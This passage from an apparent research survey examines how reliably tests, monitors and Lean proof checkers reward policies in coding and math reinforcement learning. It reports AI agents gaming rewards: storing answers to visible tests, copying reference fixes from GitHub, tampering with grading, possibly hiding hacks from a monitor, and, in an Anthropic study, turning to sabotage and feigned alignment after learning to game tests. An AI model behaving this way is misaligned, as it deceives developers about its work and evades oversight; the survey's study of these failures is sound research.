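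The 59.4% covers only problems that OpenAI selected because a strong model often failed them. Tests that reject correct patches cause such failures, so the figure is not an error rate for all of SWE-bench Verified. In their review of studies of this kind, *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) note that estimating the rate for the whole benchmark would require a representative sample.

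The audit still implies a minimum share of flawed problems. The 59.4% it found flawed amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full 500, even if every other problem is sound. Epoch AI, a research organization, estimated that 5–10% of the problems are flawed, which is compatible with the audit only if OpenAI's engineers applied a stricter standard. The audit's selection of problems also hides the opposite error, tests that accept wrong patches, because models pass such problems easily and few would have entered the sample.

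Some models pass flawed problems by remembering them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning which version of the software had introduced it. Training on such a problem would reward memory of the original fix.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a set of longer tasks, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing that set too. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In the audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the public set. In a second review,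 five engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

Unlike the February figure, these figures are shares of the whole public set, although neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged. They also show that a high pass rate doesn't prove that the tests are sound. If 30% of the tasks are broken and a model passes 80.3% of all tasks, the broken tasks it passes make up at least a tenth of the set.

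Repairing benchmark tasks takes a lot of work. Rajan (2026) reports in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* that the engineers behind the second version of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 hours and repaired or retired 480 of the 731 tasks.

### When a hard task is a broken one

In training, a policy learns from such flaws. The developer sees only the share of rollouts that the tests accept, not the share that are correct. If the tests reject nearly every correct patch that differs from the reference fix, the accepted share stays near zero however good the policy is. The task then looks hard even though the policy may be solving it every time.

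The Qwen team found signs of this in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). They used an AI agent, which ran commands and read the tests, to check whether each training task's description was clear and whether the tests matched it. Defective tasks were much more common among those an internal Qwen model never solved than among those it solved often. Removing the tasks that the agent judged defective improved the trained policy's scores on SWE-bench Pro and a multilingual version of SWE-bench, and left its score on SWE-bench Verified about the same.

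Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide much stronger evidence in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, an audit of the SWE-Gym training collection. Models from the Claude and GPT families examined each check in the fail-to-pass tests without knowing how often any policy had solved the task. If either model suspected a check, AI agents wrote alternative fixes that followed the issue but differed from the reference fix in the suspect detail. A task counted as flawed only if its tests rejected a reasonable alternative.

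By this standard, 55% of 2,001 tasks were flawed. In a sample of 512 tasks used for training, the tests rejected correct fixes on 74% of the tasks that Qwen3.5-9B never solved in eight attempts, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. AI models judged which alternatives were reasonable, but human labels from an earlier study show a similar contrast (61% and 21%).

When Zhang and colleagues added the missing requirement to each task's description, the model solved the task an average of 2.1 more times in eight attempts. On one task, adding a single sentence raised the number of successes from zero to seven. The average change was zero on tasks that they measured again without changing the description.

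Developers often drop tasks that the policy never solves. This easily removes many flawed tasks, but those tasks do little harm, because a group in which every rollout fails gives no gradient. In the SWE-Gym runs, the never-solved flawed tasks supplied 11.1% of all groups but only 0.9% of those with a gradient. Dropping never-solved tasks keeps all the flawed tasks that the policy sometimes solved, which made up 16.6% of the tasks and supplied 19.5% of the groups with a gradient.

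One such task is to add a warning that a certain kind of input will no longer be supported. The issue doesn't specify the wording, but the test requires the original developer's sentence. In one group of eight rollouts, every patch added a warning. Two reproduced the sentence and passed, while four others failed only because of their wording. Under the GRPO formula, each passing patch had an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58, so the policy was learning to guess or recall the developer's sentence.

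Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B three times on each of four sets of 512 tasks. The audited set matched the original in difficulty. The table shows the share of held-out problems solved on the first attempt.

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original, with never-solved tasks replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% |
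| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Audited, with extra tests against wrong patches | 62.6% | 57.3% |

Training on the audited tasks added 2.4 and 2.7 points over training on the original set, while replacing the never-solved tasks gave no overall gain. The size of the benefit is uncertain because results from different runs overlap on each benchmark, and all the runs used one small model for 80 steps. But averaged over the two benchmarks, every run on audited tasks gained more than every run on the original ones. Part of the gain may come from the never-solved tasks that passed the audit, because the policy began to solve some of these during training.

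### Wrong patches that pass

Estimates of how many passing patches are wrong vary widely, partly because the studies define "wrong" differently. SWE-bench normally runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) also ran all the other tests in each project. In *SWE-ABS* (2026), Yu, Cao and colleagues wrote stronger tests and ran them on patches from 30 leading agents. Zhang and colleagues counted a patch as wrong only if two AI models judged it incorrect and it behaved differently from both the old code and the reference fix when run.

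METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of three software projects review 296 AI-written patches and decide whether they would accept each one, without telling them who or what had written it (METR, 2026). The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes and accepted only 68% of them, so METR adjusted the AI models' results to account for this strictness.

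| Study | Passing patches counted as wrong or unacceptable | Share |
|---|---|---|
| *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* | Failed the project's other tests | 7.8% |
| Yu and colleagues | Failed stronger tests | 19.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Judged incorrect, with a counterexample | 26.1% |
| METR | Not good enough to merge, after adjustment | about half |

Like reward precision, these figures depend on the policy's pass rate as well as on the tests. METR's figure also reflects a stricter standard than correctness. Maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't fix the problem or broke other code, and others because the code was untidy or ignored the project's conventions. A policy trained on tests alone gets no reward for following those conventions.

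METR also checked whether the tests had rejected acceptable patches, and found that they had on only one of 27 issues. OpenAI's audit found flawed tests far more often because it covered problems that a strong model kept failing.

Stronger tests may reject valid patches. Wu and colleagues report that the *SWE-ABS* team had to revise or remove new tests on 53 of the 500 tasks because the tests were tied to the reference fix. In the study behind the 7.8% figure, 260 of 877 passing patches behaved differently from the reference on automatically generated tests. The researchers inspected 77 of these by hand and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, but could not decide about the other 51. Issues often lack the detail needed to determine what the program should do.

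Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 try to write patches that would pass the tests on 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks without resolving the issue. It succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks, counting only patches that behaved differently from the reference fix when run. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 57.8%. Rajan published the study in June 2026 and revised these figures in November. A test suite's vulnerability therefore depends on the model attacking it, and a stronger policy may find weaknesses that an earlier audit missed.

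Most policies are not told to cheat, so Rajan also examined 873 passing attempts whose patches differed from the reference fix and which developers had used to train an open coding model. In 19.4% of them, the patch and the reference fix gave different results on a case described in the issue. A model reviewing the evidence judged 6.9% of the patches to be wrong fixes and most of the other differences to be harmless. Some of the wrong fixes handled only the exact case in the test. No person checked these labels, and a second model judged somewhat more of the patches to be wrong.

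It is less clear how much these wrong patches harm training. Zhang and colleagues' extra tests caught about a quarter of the wrong patches in a sample from training, but adding them did not detectably change the policy's held-out scores (see the table of training results). In a separate experiment, Zhang found that leaky tests for short Python exercises also did little harm. But the held-out benchmarks accept wrong patches too, so they could not have shown whether the extra tests led the policy to write fewer of them. *Arctic-SWE* reports a gain from stronger tests, but only from single runs.

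### Larger projects and visible tests

Developers who ask an agent to write a whole program often let it see the tests and keep working until the tests pass. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how misleading those tests can become. Agents write 30 projects from scratch, ranging from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the hidden tests check the same features in combination. In a database project, for example, the visible tests join two tables or group rows, while a hidden test may do both in one query.

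The researchers used a search program that repeatedly prompted an agent to improve its code, in some cases keeping the version with the highest visible score. They did not train the models, so this is closer to best-of-n selection than to reinforcement learning, but it still optimizes against a verifier.

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, whatever the project's size. The difference between visible and hidden scores was larger for weaker models and grew with the length of the reference program. The 90th percentile of this difference rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in length, though length explained only about 21% of the variation.

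Part of this trend may arise because the larger projects have fewer tests relative to their size. The small projects average 53 visible tests for about 5,100 lines of reference code, or about ten per thousand lines. The largest average 54 for about 45,600 lines, or just over one per thousand.

Zhao and colleagues call the difference a reward hacking gap, but it also includes failures that involve no cheating. Agents built features that worked separately but not together far more often than they deliberately cheated. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones because its features did not work together.

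In another clear case of cheating, an agent asked to write a compiler produced a program that stored the answers to the visible tests. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search selected the fake because its visible score was higher.

When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap shrank from 35 points to 9 on the database project but grew by 25 on the compiler project. They also tested a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had developed under continuous human supervision with a respected set of more than 900 test programs. It passed 97.8% of *SpecBench*'s visible tests but only 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all the failures came from invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected, which the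 development tests did not cover.

Wu and colleagues review results that show a similar effect on repairs to existing software. Claude 3.7 Sonnet revised its patches using tests that another system had generated. The number of patches passing those tests rose by 22, from 229 to 251, but the number that also passed a withheld evaluation rose by only eight, from 179 to 187.

### Monitoring how the policy found its answer

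Even perfect tests can't distinguish a patch the policy worked out from a copy of the original fix found on the internet. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that a frontier model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the SWE-bench Pro tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them. The model could therefore have solved about two thirds of these tasks without copying, but the tests gave it no incentive to do so.

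The Qwen team found related behavior during training, even after removing later changes from the projects' histories and disabling the network where tasks didn't need it. Rollouts in which the policy retrieved material from the solution passed 72.34% of the time, versus 59.99% overall. Rollouts in which it tampered with the tests or grading passed less often than average, so by then the policy gained more from looking for the answer than from tampering.

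They responded with a monitor that read each rollout's commands, network requests and edits, and penalized the policy for obtaining information in suspicious ways. Periodically during training, an AI reviewer examined recent rollouts for new shortcuts, and the team added recurring ones to the monitor's list.

The table compares policies trained with and without the monitor. A pass is hacked if it triggered the monitor and clean otherwise. The last column is the sum of clean and hacked passes.

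| Benchmark | Monitor in training | Clean passes | Hacked passes | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | No | 36.49% | 41.35% | 77.84% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Yes | 64.98% | 0.70% | 65.68% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | No | 50.73% | 23.76% | 74.49% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Yes | 66.33% | 0.84% | 67.17% |
| SWE-bench Pro | No | 33.43% | 20.61% | 54.04% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Yes | 50.27% | 0.13% | 50.40% |
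| Average | No | 40.22% | 28.57% | 68.79% |
| Average | Yes | 60.53% | 0.56% | 61.09% |

With monitoring, hacked passes fell on average from 28.57% to 0.56%, and clean passes rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. A developer looking only at test results would have chosen the unmonitored policy, because its total pass rate was almost 8 percentage points higher.

The result is weaker because the same monitor supplied the penalty and counted the hacks. A policy that learned to hide its hacks would also have triggered the monitor less often, and its undetected hacks would have counted as clean passes. The regular updates make this less likely but do not rule it out. Running both policies with every known source of the answers blocked would be a more independent test.

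### Does every fixed verifier eventually fail?

The Qwen team concludes from these and other results that no fixed reward function can stay effective as a policy becomes more capable, so developers must keep improving the verifier along with the policy. They argue, among other things, that a verifier captures only part of what the user wants, and that training pushes the policy to exploit the difference. They also cite Rice's theorem in a footnote, which implies that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it behaves as intended.

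The theorem barely supports the conclusion. It holds however capable the policy is, so it can't explain why a verifier would get worse as the policy improves. It also allows for a verifier that never accepts a wrong program, as long as it sometimes rejects a correct one.

The experiments are more persuasive. In the unmonitored run, the share of clean passes fell sharply late in training while the tests' pass rate could stay high. Rajan's two attackers also show that a more capable model can exploit more of the same test suites. But the Qwen team compared an updated monitor with no monitor, so isolating the effect of the updates would require a run with the initial monitor left unchanged.

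Other results show that decline is not automatic. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, the extra tests rejected about 19% of the passing patches on the tasks they covered, and this share showed no sign of growing during training. In *SpecBench*, more capable models had smaller gaps. Zhang and colleagues' runs were short and *SpecBench* involved no training, so neither can rule out a later decline. The experiments with added errors suggested that the danger comes from wrong outputs that earn reward more reliably than honest work. A more capable policy is better at finding such outputs, but it also earns more reward from honest work.

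A fixed verifier can also stop being useful without any hacking, once the policy passes every task and no group gives a gradient.

### From gaming tests to other misbehavior

A policy that learns to game tests may also change in ways unrelated to code. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a pretrained model information about ways to game tests, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that could be gamed in these ways. The model learned to game the tests, but it also began to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to share its developers' goals, and attempt sabotage while working as a coding agent, although the training had not rewarded any of this.

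Standard safety training on chat-style prompts made the model behave well in similar chats, but the misbehavior persisted on agentic tasks. Preventing the gaming was effective, as was telling the model during training that gaming was acceptable, even though the model still learned to game. This suggests that the misbehavior came partly from the model learning to see itself as breaking the rules.

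If so, rewarding an honest but mistaken patch should be less dangerous than rewarding a deliberate trick, even though the test suite wrongly passes both. The experiment didn't test this directly, and it made gaming unusually likely by describing the methods in advance.

Later work suggests that models can pick up this habit from very little data. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Khalifa and colleagues in which cheating in 1% of the fine-tuning examples led to severe reward hacking once reinforcement learning began. Rajan found a larger share of wrong fixes, 6.9%, in a public training set, but that figure includes ordinary mistakes as well as patches tailored to the tests.

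## Lean as a proof checker

A proof can settle a claim about all of a program's possible inputs, while a test suite runs the program on only a few of them. Lean is a programming language in which people and models write proofs that a computer can check step by step. Gupta and Joshi mention an earlier survey that described automatic checks as almost immune to reward hacking, on the grounds that a policy cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker. This is nearly right for proof checkers, but Lean only checks proofs of formal statements, and a person or a model has to write each statement first.

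### What the kernel checks

Lean treats a mathematical statement as a type, in the programmer's sense of a kind of data, and a proof as a piece of data of that type. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, give a short example, the theorem that if P and Q are both true, then so are Q and P:

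```
theorem swap : ∀ P Q : Prop, P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P :=
  fun P Q ⟨hp, hq⟩ => ⟨hq, hp⟩
```

The first line is the formal statement. The second is the proof, a function that takes a proof hp of P and a proof hq of Q and returns them in the opposite order. Lean would reject the proof if it returned them in the original order, because the first item has to be a proof of Q and hp is a proof of P.

A small program called the kernel does this checking. People rarely write long proofs in this form. Instead, they use tactics, which are commands that build the proof. For example, the two tactics "intro P Q h; simp [h]" also prove the theorem above. A tactic can run a long search or even contain a bug without causing an invalid proof to be accepted, because the kernel checks whatever the tactic produces. A reader therefore has to trust only the kernel and Lean's three standard axioms.

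If Lean's kernel works correctly, its false positive rate on a formal statement is zero, so reward precision is 100% even at low pass rates. Lean can still reject correct work, because a valid proof may exceed the time limit and a correct argument in ordinary language doesn't count until someone writes it in Lean.

### Very hard theorems

Several AI proofs from late 2026 show how well proof checking works on hard problems. Anthropic reports that Claude's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which follows the argument of Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor, contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines. It uses only Lean's three standard axioms and passed two external checkers. Radar Digital's *Claude and the Riemann hypothesis* reports that more than 175,000 modules of the November proof of the hypothesis passed formal checks, including checks by two independent verifiers.

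In December, Claude settled the invariant subspace problem. The paper is five pages long, and its proof passed a machine check, as Antipov (2026) reports in *5 страниц против столетия исследований*. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional, separable complex Hilbert space must map some smaller closed subspace, other than the one containing only zero, into itself. Claude constructed an operator that does not. Chip.pl's *Claude rzuca wyzwanie matematyce* (2026) outlines the method, which joins increasingly large finite-dimensional spaces, uses operators that give zero when applied enough times, and adds small perturbations so that the sequence has a limit in infinite dimensions.

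In *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Go Check Yourself rebuilt the Lean proof and ran it through three separately written kernels, all of which accepted it. The auditors also expanded every definition in the formal statement to check that it was about Hilbert spaces. Mathematicians already had counterexamples for Banach spaces, a broader class, so if the formal statement had been about those, the kernels would still have accepted the proof, but the result would not have been new.

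### Learning when proofs are rare

A perfect verifier does not help a policy that never finds a proof. GRPO gets no gradient from a theorem when every rollout fails to prove it. AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that Hubert and colleagues describe, uses a different algorithm but has the same problem, because it learns from the proofs it finds and discards its failed attempts.

AlphaProof uses a 3-billion-parameter network that takes an unfinished proof, proposes tactics and estimates how many more steps are needed. A tree search tries the tactics and uses the estimates to choose which branches to pursue. Each tactic reduces the reward by one point, so training favors short proofs.

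Training it took far more problems than people had written in Lean. The team had about 3,500 problems with formal statements by human experts, so it used a version of Gemini to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into around 80 million formal statements. The translation took about 100,000 TPU days (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips), compared with 80,000 for the main reinforcement learning.

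Many of the translations were wrong, but the errors did less harm than a wrong answer key would have. AlphaProof's task was to prove the formal statement, even if it differed from the original problem, so rewarding a valid proof was always correct. The system also chose at random whether to prove or disprove each statement. A disproof is a proof of the statement's negation, and the same kernel checks it, so AlphaProof could still learn from a mistranslation that made a statement false.

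A scheduler gave priority to new statements and to those AlphaProof solved only sometimes. After a failure, it allowed a longer search on the next attempt, up to a limit. If a statement stayed unsolved after several attempts, the scheduler lowered its priority.

For the hardest problems, the team trained AlphaProof again on variants of the one theorem it was trying to prove. Gemini and some simpler programs wrote hundreds of thousands of these variants, including special cases, generalizations and possible intermediate steps. AlphaProof can prove some of them even when it can't yet prove the original theorem, and what it learns from them may help it do so. The table shows the share of problems it solved on two collections that experts had translated by hand.

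| Method | Computing per problem | Past International Mathematical Olympiad problems | Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 TPU minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search | 12 TPU hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants | 50 TPU days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants | 500 TPU days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The run in the last row used a thousand times as much computing as the 12-hour search, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the variants. On the olympiad problems, each tenfold increase in computing added about 4 points with search and 5 with variants. The search results stop at 12 hours, so they don't show whether search alone would have leveled off with a thousand times more computing.

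At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five human contestants solved. Each solution took two or three days of training on variants of the problem. These problems ask for an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini proposed 500 candidate answers for each, and AlphaProof tried to disprove them. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers on one problem and 98% on another, but only 7% on the hardest.

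*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), a paper on proving programs correct, lists several open provers trained by reinforcement learning. One of them, Kimina-Prover, can also train on a single problem. The paper reports that general-purpose agents with access to Lean now compete with specialized provers on standard benchmarks without extra training. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) cites LongCat-Flash-Prover, which combines the two approaches by using reinforcement learning to train a prover that works with tools.

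### When the formal statement is wrong

A mistranslation matters much more when somebody takes the proof as a solution to the original problem. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) looked for such errors in five widely used collections of Lean problems. They wrote programs that search for common mistakes and ran them on 13 versions of the collections, about 10,000 problems in all. The programs raised 4,833 warnings, and in 398 cases they also produced a certificate that Lean can check, such as a counterexample to the statement.

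These numbers are not error rates, because several of the versions are copies of one another and one problem can set off several warnings. The programs also miss many errors because they can't check whether a statement means what its author intended. Just over half of the certified defects (208) are in one collection, ProverBench, where the main fault was axioms or placeholders that let a prover assume what it was supposed to prove. The largest collection, FormalMath, had 141 certified defects among its 5,560 problems.

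One of the FormalMath problems shows how a small detail can reverse a statement. It defines two sets of numbers, with a and b running over the positive whole numbers:

M = all numbers of the form a² + 1

N = all numbers of the form b² − 4b + 5

M contains 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on. Since b² − 4b + 5 equals (b − 2)² + 1, N contains the same numbers and also 1, which comes from b = 2. The task is to find the relationship between the sets, and the answer is that M is a proper subset of N.

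The Lean version uses natural numbers, and Lean's subtraction on them returns 0 whenever the true result would be negative. For b = 1, b² − 4b should be −3, but Lean evaluates it to 0, so the whole expression is 5 instead of 2. The expression is also 5 for b = 2 and b = 3. N therefore loses 1 and 2 and consists of 5, 10, 17 and so on. In Lean, N is a proper subset of M, the reverse of the intended theorem.

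No prover can prove this statement, though AlphaProof could have disproved it. A developer who sees only failures might conclude that the problem is very hard, as with the software tasks whose tests rejected correct patches.

A missing hypothesis can have the same effect. One competition problem is to prove that the line segments joining 997 points in a plane have at least 1,991 different midpoints. An early Lean version in the collection CombiBench did not require the points to be distinct. If all 997 are in the same place, there is only one midpoint, so the Lean statement is false.

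It isn't always obvious which hypotheses a theorem needs. Ammanamanchi and colleagues' main example of a missing hypothesis is a textbook exercise about linear maps, which the Lean version states without the textbook's restriction to finite-dimensional spaces. They mistakenly say that the result can fail without this restriction. One of Lean's standard axioms is a form of the axiom of choice, which implies that the subspace the exercise asks for exists in any dimension. The Lean version is therefore more general than the textbook's and still true.

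Other errors make a problem too easy. Another early CombiBench statement concerned an infinite repeating word with shortest period N. The Lean version required that the word not repeat with any period smaller than N, but that includes zero, and every word trivially "repeats" after zero steps. No word satisfies the hypotheses, so a prover can derive any conclusion from them. The kernel correctly accepts such a proof, although it doesn't address the original problem. A policy rewarded for such proofs might learn to look for contradictions in the hypotheses before trying anything else.

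The same kind of thing happened with one of the hundreds of unsolved problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, many of which now have formal versions. In 2025 Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, proved the formal version of problem 124 without human help. The formal statement turned out to be weaker than what Erdős had meant, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that nobody had noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. A surprisingly short proof of a famous problem is therefore a good reason to check that the formal statement matches the intended problem.

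Errors that make problems unprovable lower benchmark scores, while errors that make problems easier raise them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems with certified defects by hand. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B had solved none of the originals, which were unprovable. After the corrections, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. On ProofNet, a collection of university textbook exercises where many of the errors had made problems easier, scores fell after correction. A prover's total score on a benchmark with both kinds of error may be reasonable even though many individual results are wrong.

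Language models can help find such errors but are not reliable enough to replace human reviewers. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. It was least reliable at spotting mistakes in the original problem and only slightly better at spotting translations that misrepresented the problem.

### Faults in the software around the kernel

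The kernel also can't reject a proof that never reaches it. Until version 4.20.0, Lean had a bug in the software that passes proofs to the kernel. One tactic, which searches the library for a useful theorem, could leave a gap in a proof without the usual warning. If a certain kind of type error also occurred, Lean dropped the theorem before the kernel checked it and reported no problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found at least three proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that passed this way, one on the benchmark miniF2F and two on Putnam problems.

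They warn that provers trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any such weakness. Three proofs cannot show that training taught the model to do this, because a stuck model might well use a search tactic anyway. But the bug is exploitable, because the model could trigger it by writing ordinary-looking text.

Some shortcuts get past Lean's kernel by adding an assumption that the kernel accepts without proof. One Lean tactic runs compiled code and treats the result as proved, so a compiler bug can lead to a proof of a false statement. Benchmarks can create a similar problem by leaving a placeholder in place of a proof. Lean then lists the statement as a known fact, so a prover can prove the statement by citing it.

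The Lean community has released a stricter checker called comparator, which allows only a conservative set of axioms and rejects tactics that rely on compiled code. Ammanamanchi and colleagues caution that it does not cover every failure of this kind and recommend using it with an up-to-date version of Lean.

During the search, AlphaProof's developers used a modified version of Lean with faster tactics and a private placeholder for unfinished parts of a proof. They then checked every finished proof with the standard version and used another command to confirm that it relied on no axioms beyond the three standard ones. These checks could still miss a flaw in the kernel itself. Running several independently written kernels, as the auditors did for the invariant subspace proof, reduces that risk because the same flaw would have to exist in all of them.

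### Checking ordinary answers with proofs

Lean can also check answers to problems in ordinary language if a model first turns each problem and answer into a theorem. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trained policies this way without an answer key.

In one example, x and y are positive numbers with 3x + 4y < 72, and the task is to find the largest possible value of xy(72 − 3x − 4y). The proposed answer is 1,152. A 72-billion-parameter judge wrongly assumed that x and y were equal, but the maximum occurs at x = 8 and y = 6. The Lean theorem states that 1,152 is the least upper bound of the expression's values, and a prover found a proof.

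JURY-RL works as follows:

1. The policy answers each problem eight times, and the most common answer becomes the candidate.
2. A translation model writes up to eight formal statements of the problem with that answer.
3. A second model looks for a statement that matches the original problem.
4. A prover makes up to 16 attempts to prove the chosen statement, and Lean checks them.
5. If a proof passes, every rollout with the candidate answer earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0.

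If no proof passes, the candidate may be wrong, or the translator or the prover may have failed. JURY-RL then gives the candidate a small penalty and ranks the other answers by how common they are. This keeps a gradient in groups that would otherwise have none, but much of it is unreliable. When the most common answer was wrong, about 78–85% of the groups contained no correct rollout, so any positive reward in those groups went to another wrong answer.

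The team trained three models on 7,500 competition problems. The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks, five of them in mathematics.

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 23.95 | 28.01 | 29.48 |
| Most common answer | 32.64 | 30.92 | 41.42 |
| Language-model judge | 33.98 | 30.88 | 41.61 |
| JURY-RL | 35.40 | 31.85 | 43.90 |
| Answer key | 35.56 | 31.53 | 43.90 |

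Training with JURY-RL, which uses no human labels, came very close to training with the answer key. For Qwen2.5-7B, though, the results are that close only when benchmarks outside mathematics are included. On the five mathematics benchmarks, the answer key averaged 48.4 and JURY-RL averaged 46.9. The gap was larger on the two hardest, where the answer key scored 18.3% to JURY-RL's 13.8% on AIME 2024 and 11.3% to 7.5% on AIME 2025.

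Differences of a point or two may also be noise. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues kept the Lean check but rewarded the most common answer whenever the check failed. This is equivalent to leaving Lean out, because the most common answer earns the reward whether or not Lean confirms it. Yet Qwen2.5-7B scored 34.16 in this run and 41.42 in the run that rewarded the most common answer without Lean. Either the runs differed in something besides the reward, or results can vary by several points between runs.

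### Wrong answers with valid proofs

On the training problems, JURY-RL's Lean check accepted 88.0% of the answers that were correct according to the answer key, and 84.5% of the answers it accepted were correct. The judge accepted 96.1% of the correct answers, but only 75.9% of the answers it accepted were correct.

Chen and colleagues attribute the incorrect acceptances to translation into Lean, since Lean does not accept invalid proofs. The model that compares each Lean statement with the original problem has a precision of 87.7% on MATH-500 and 80–82% on two outside benchmarks, so some of the statements it passes are unfaithful. A few of the apparent errors may also come from faults in the answer key or in answer matching, as in Zhu and Kang's data.

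Like any reward precision, the 84.5% depends on how often the policy is right. Chen and colleagues report that the most common answer was correct for 50.9% of problems at the start of training and 67.9% at the end, while Lean confirmed it for 53.0% and 70.7%. These figures fit a constant precision of 84.5% and a constant true positive rate of 88%. If both stay constant while correct answers become more common, the false positive rate must rise. It roughly doubles here, from 17% to 34%, and J falls from 0.71 to 0.54.

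One likely reason is that the wrong answers that remained late in training were harder to catch, as they were for the judges in Zhou and colleagues' study. Another is that mistakes in the answer key persist throughout training, so they account for a growing share of the apparent errors as the policy makes fewer real ones.

On hard problems, even the initial rates would not be good enough. If the most common answer were correct only 10% of the time, a true positive rate of 88% and a false positive rate of 17% would give a reward precision of about 37%. Adding a translation step brings back the base-rate problem that Lean avoids when the formal statement is the task.

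Missed proofs did much less harm. The Lean check accepted only about 30% of correct answers with one attempt at each proof, and nearly 90% with 16. Precision was about 85% in both cases, and the trained policies ended up about equally accurate. This fits the earlier finding that false negatives often only delay learning.

### Do translation errors grow with difficulty?

The available figures suggest that they do, but the figures measure different things. Chen and colleagues counted how often their translator produced a statement that Lean could read. Hubert and colleagues had Lean experts judge whether AlphaProof's translations were correct, which is a much stricter test.

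| Problems | Measure | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| miniF2F (school competitions) | Lean can read it | 97.1% |
| MATH-500 | Lean can read it | 95.4% |
| Putnam | Lean can read it | 74.2% |
| ProofNet (university textbooks) | Lean can read it | 71.5% |
| AIME 2025 | Lean can read it | 66.7% |
| Putnam, 50 problems | Experts judge it correct | 64% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad, 50 problems | Experts judge it correct | 60% |

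Statements that Lean can't read don't lower precision, because they earn no reward. Chen and colleagues argue from this that failures on hard problems are harmless to precision, but statements that Lean can read and that mean something other than what was intended do lower it. The first five rows count these statements as successes.

The rows also differ in more than difficulty. Putnam problems are generally much harder to solve than textbook exercises, but the translator did slightly better on them. Subject seems to matter a great deal. In AlphaProof's test on olympiad problems, the success rate was 81.3% in algebra, 76.9% in number theory and 33.3% in combinatorics, where problems often describe games, arrangements or procedures that are awkward to define formally. These percentages are consistent with 13 of 16, 10 of 13 and 7 of 21 problems, so the gap between combinatorics and the other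 subjects is large even for such a small sample.

Combinatorics problems were also the hardest to prove. AlphaProof solved 20.3% of the past olympiad problems in combinatorics, compared with 72.6% in algebra and 75.7% in number theory. Experts had translated these test problems by hand, so translation errors in the test cannot explain the difference. Poor translations in the training data might explain part of it.

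Checking translations automatically is also difficult. Hubert and colleagues had AlphaProof try to prove that a new translation was equivalent to an expert's, which is possible only for problems that already have an expert translation. But in Lean, any two true statements are equivalent, even if they are unrelated. A prover strong enough to prove both statements could therefore prove a bad translation equivalent to the expert's. The team used a version of AlphaProof with little computing power, which makes this error less likely on hard problems but not on easy ones.

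How hard a problem is to prove is separate from how hard it is to state in Lean. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line, although its proof takes 13 million. One of the combinatorics problems at the 2024 olympiad was so hard to express that experts failed to produce a formal version on the first day. Neither study compares how faithful its translations are on problems that a given policy solves often and on problems that it solves rarely, and predicting what happens in training requires that comparison.

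## Judges that apply a task-specific rubric

A proof checker can't grade answers to open questions, such as requests for medical advice. Developers often write a rubric for each of these questions and have a language-model judge decide which criteria an answer meets. Most of the training experiments with rubrics concern medicine and science, though *The Verification Horizon* also describes a rubric verifier for web interfaces.

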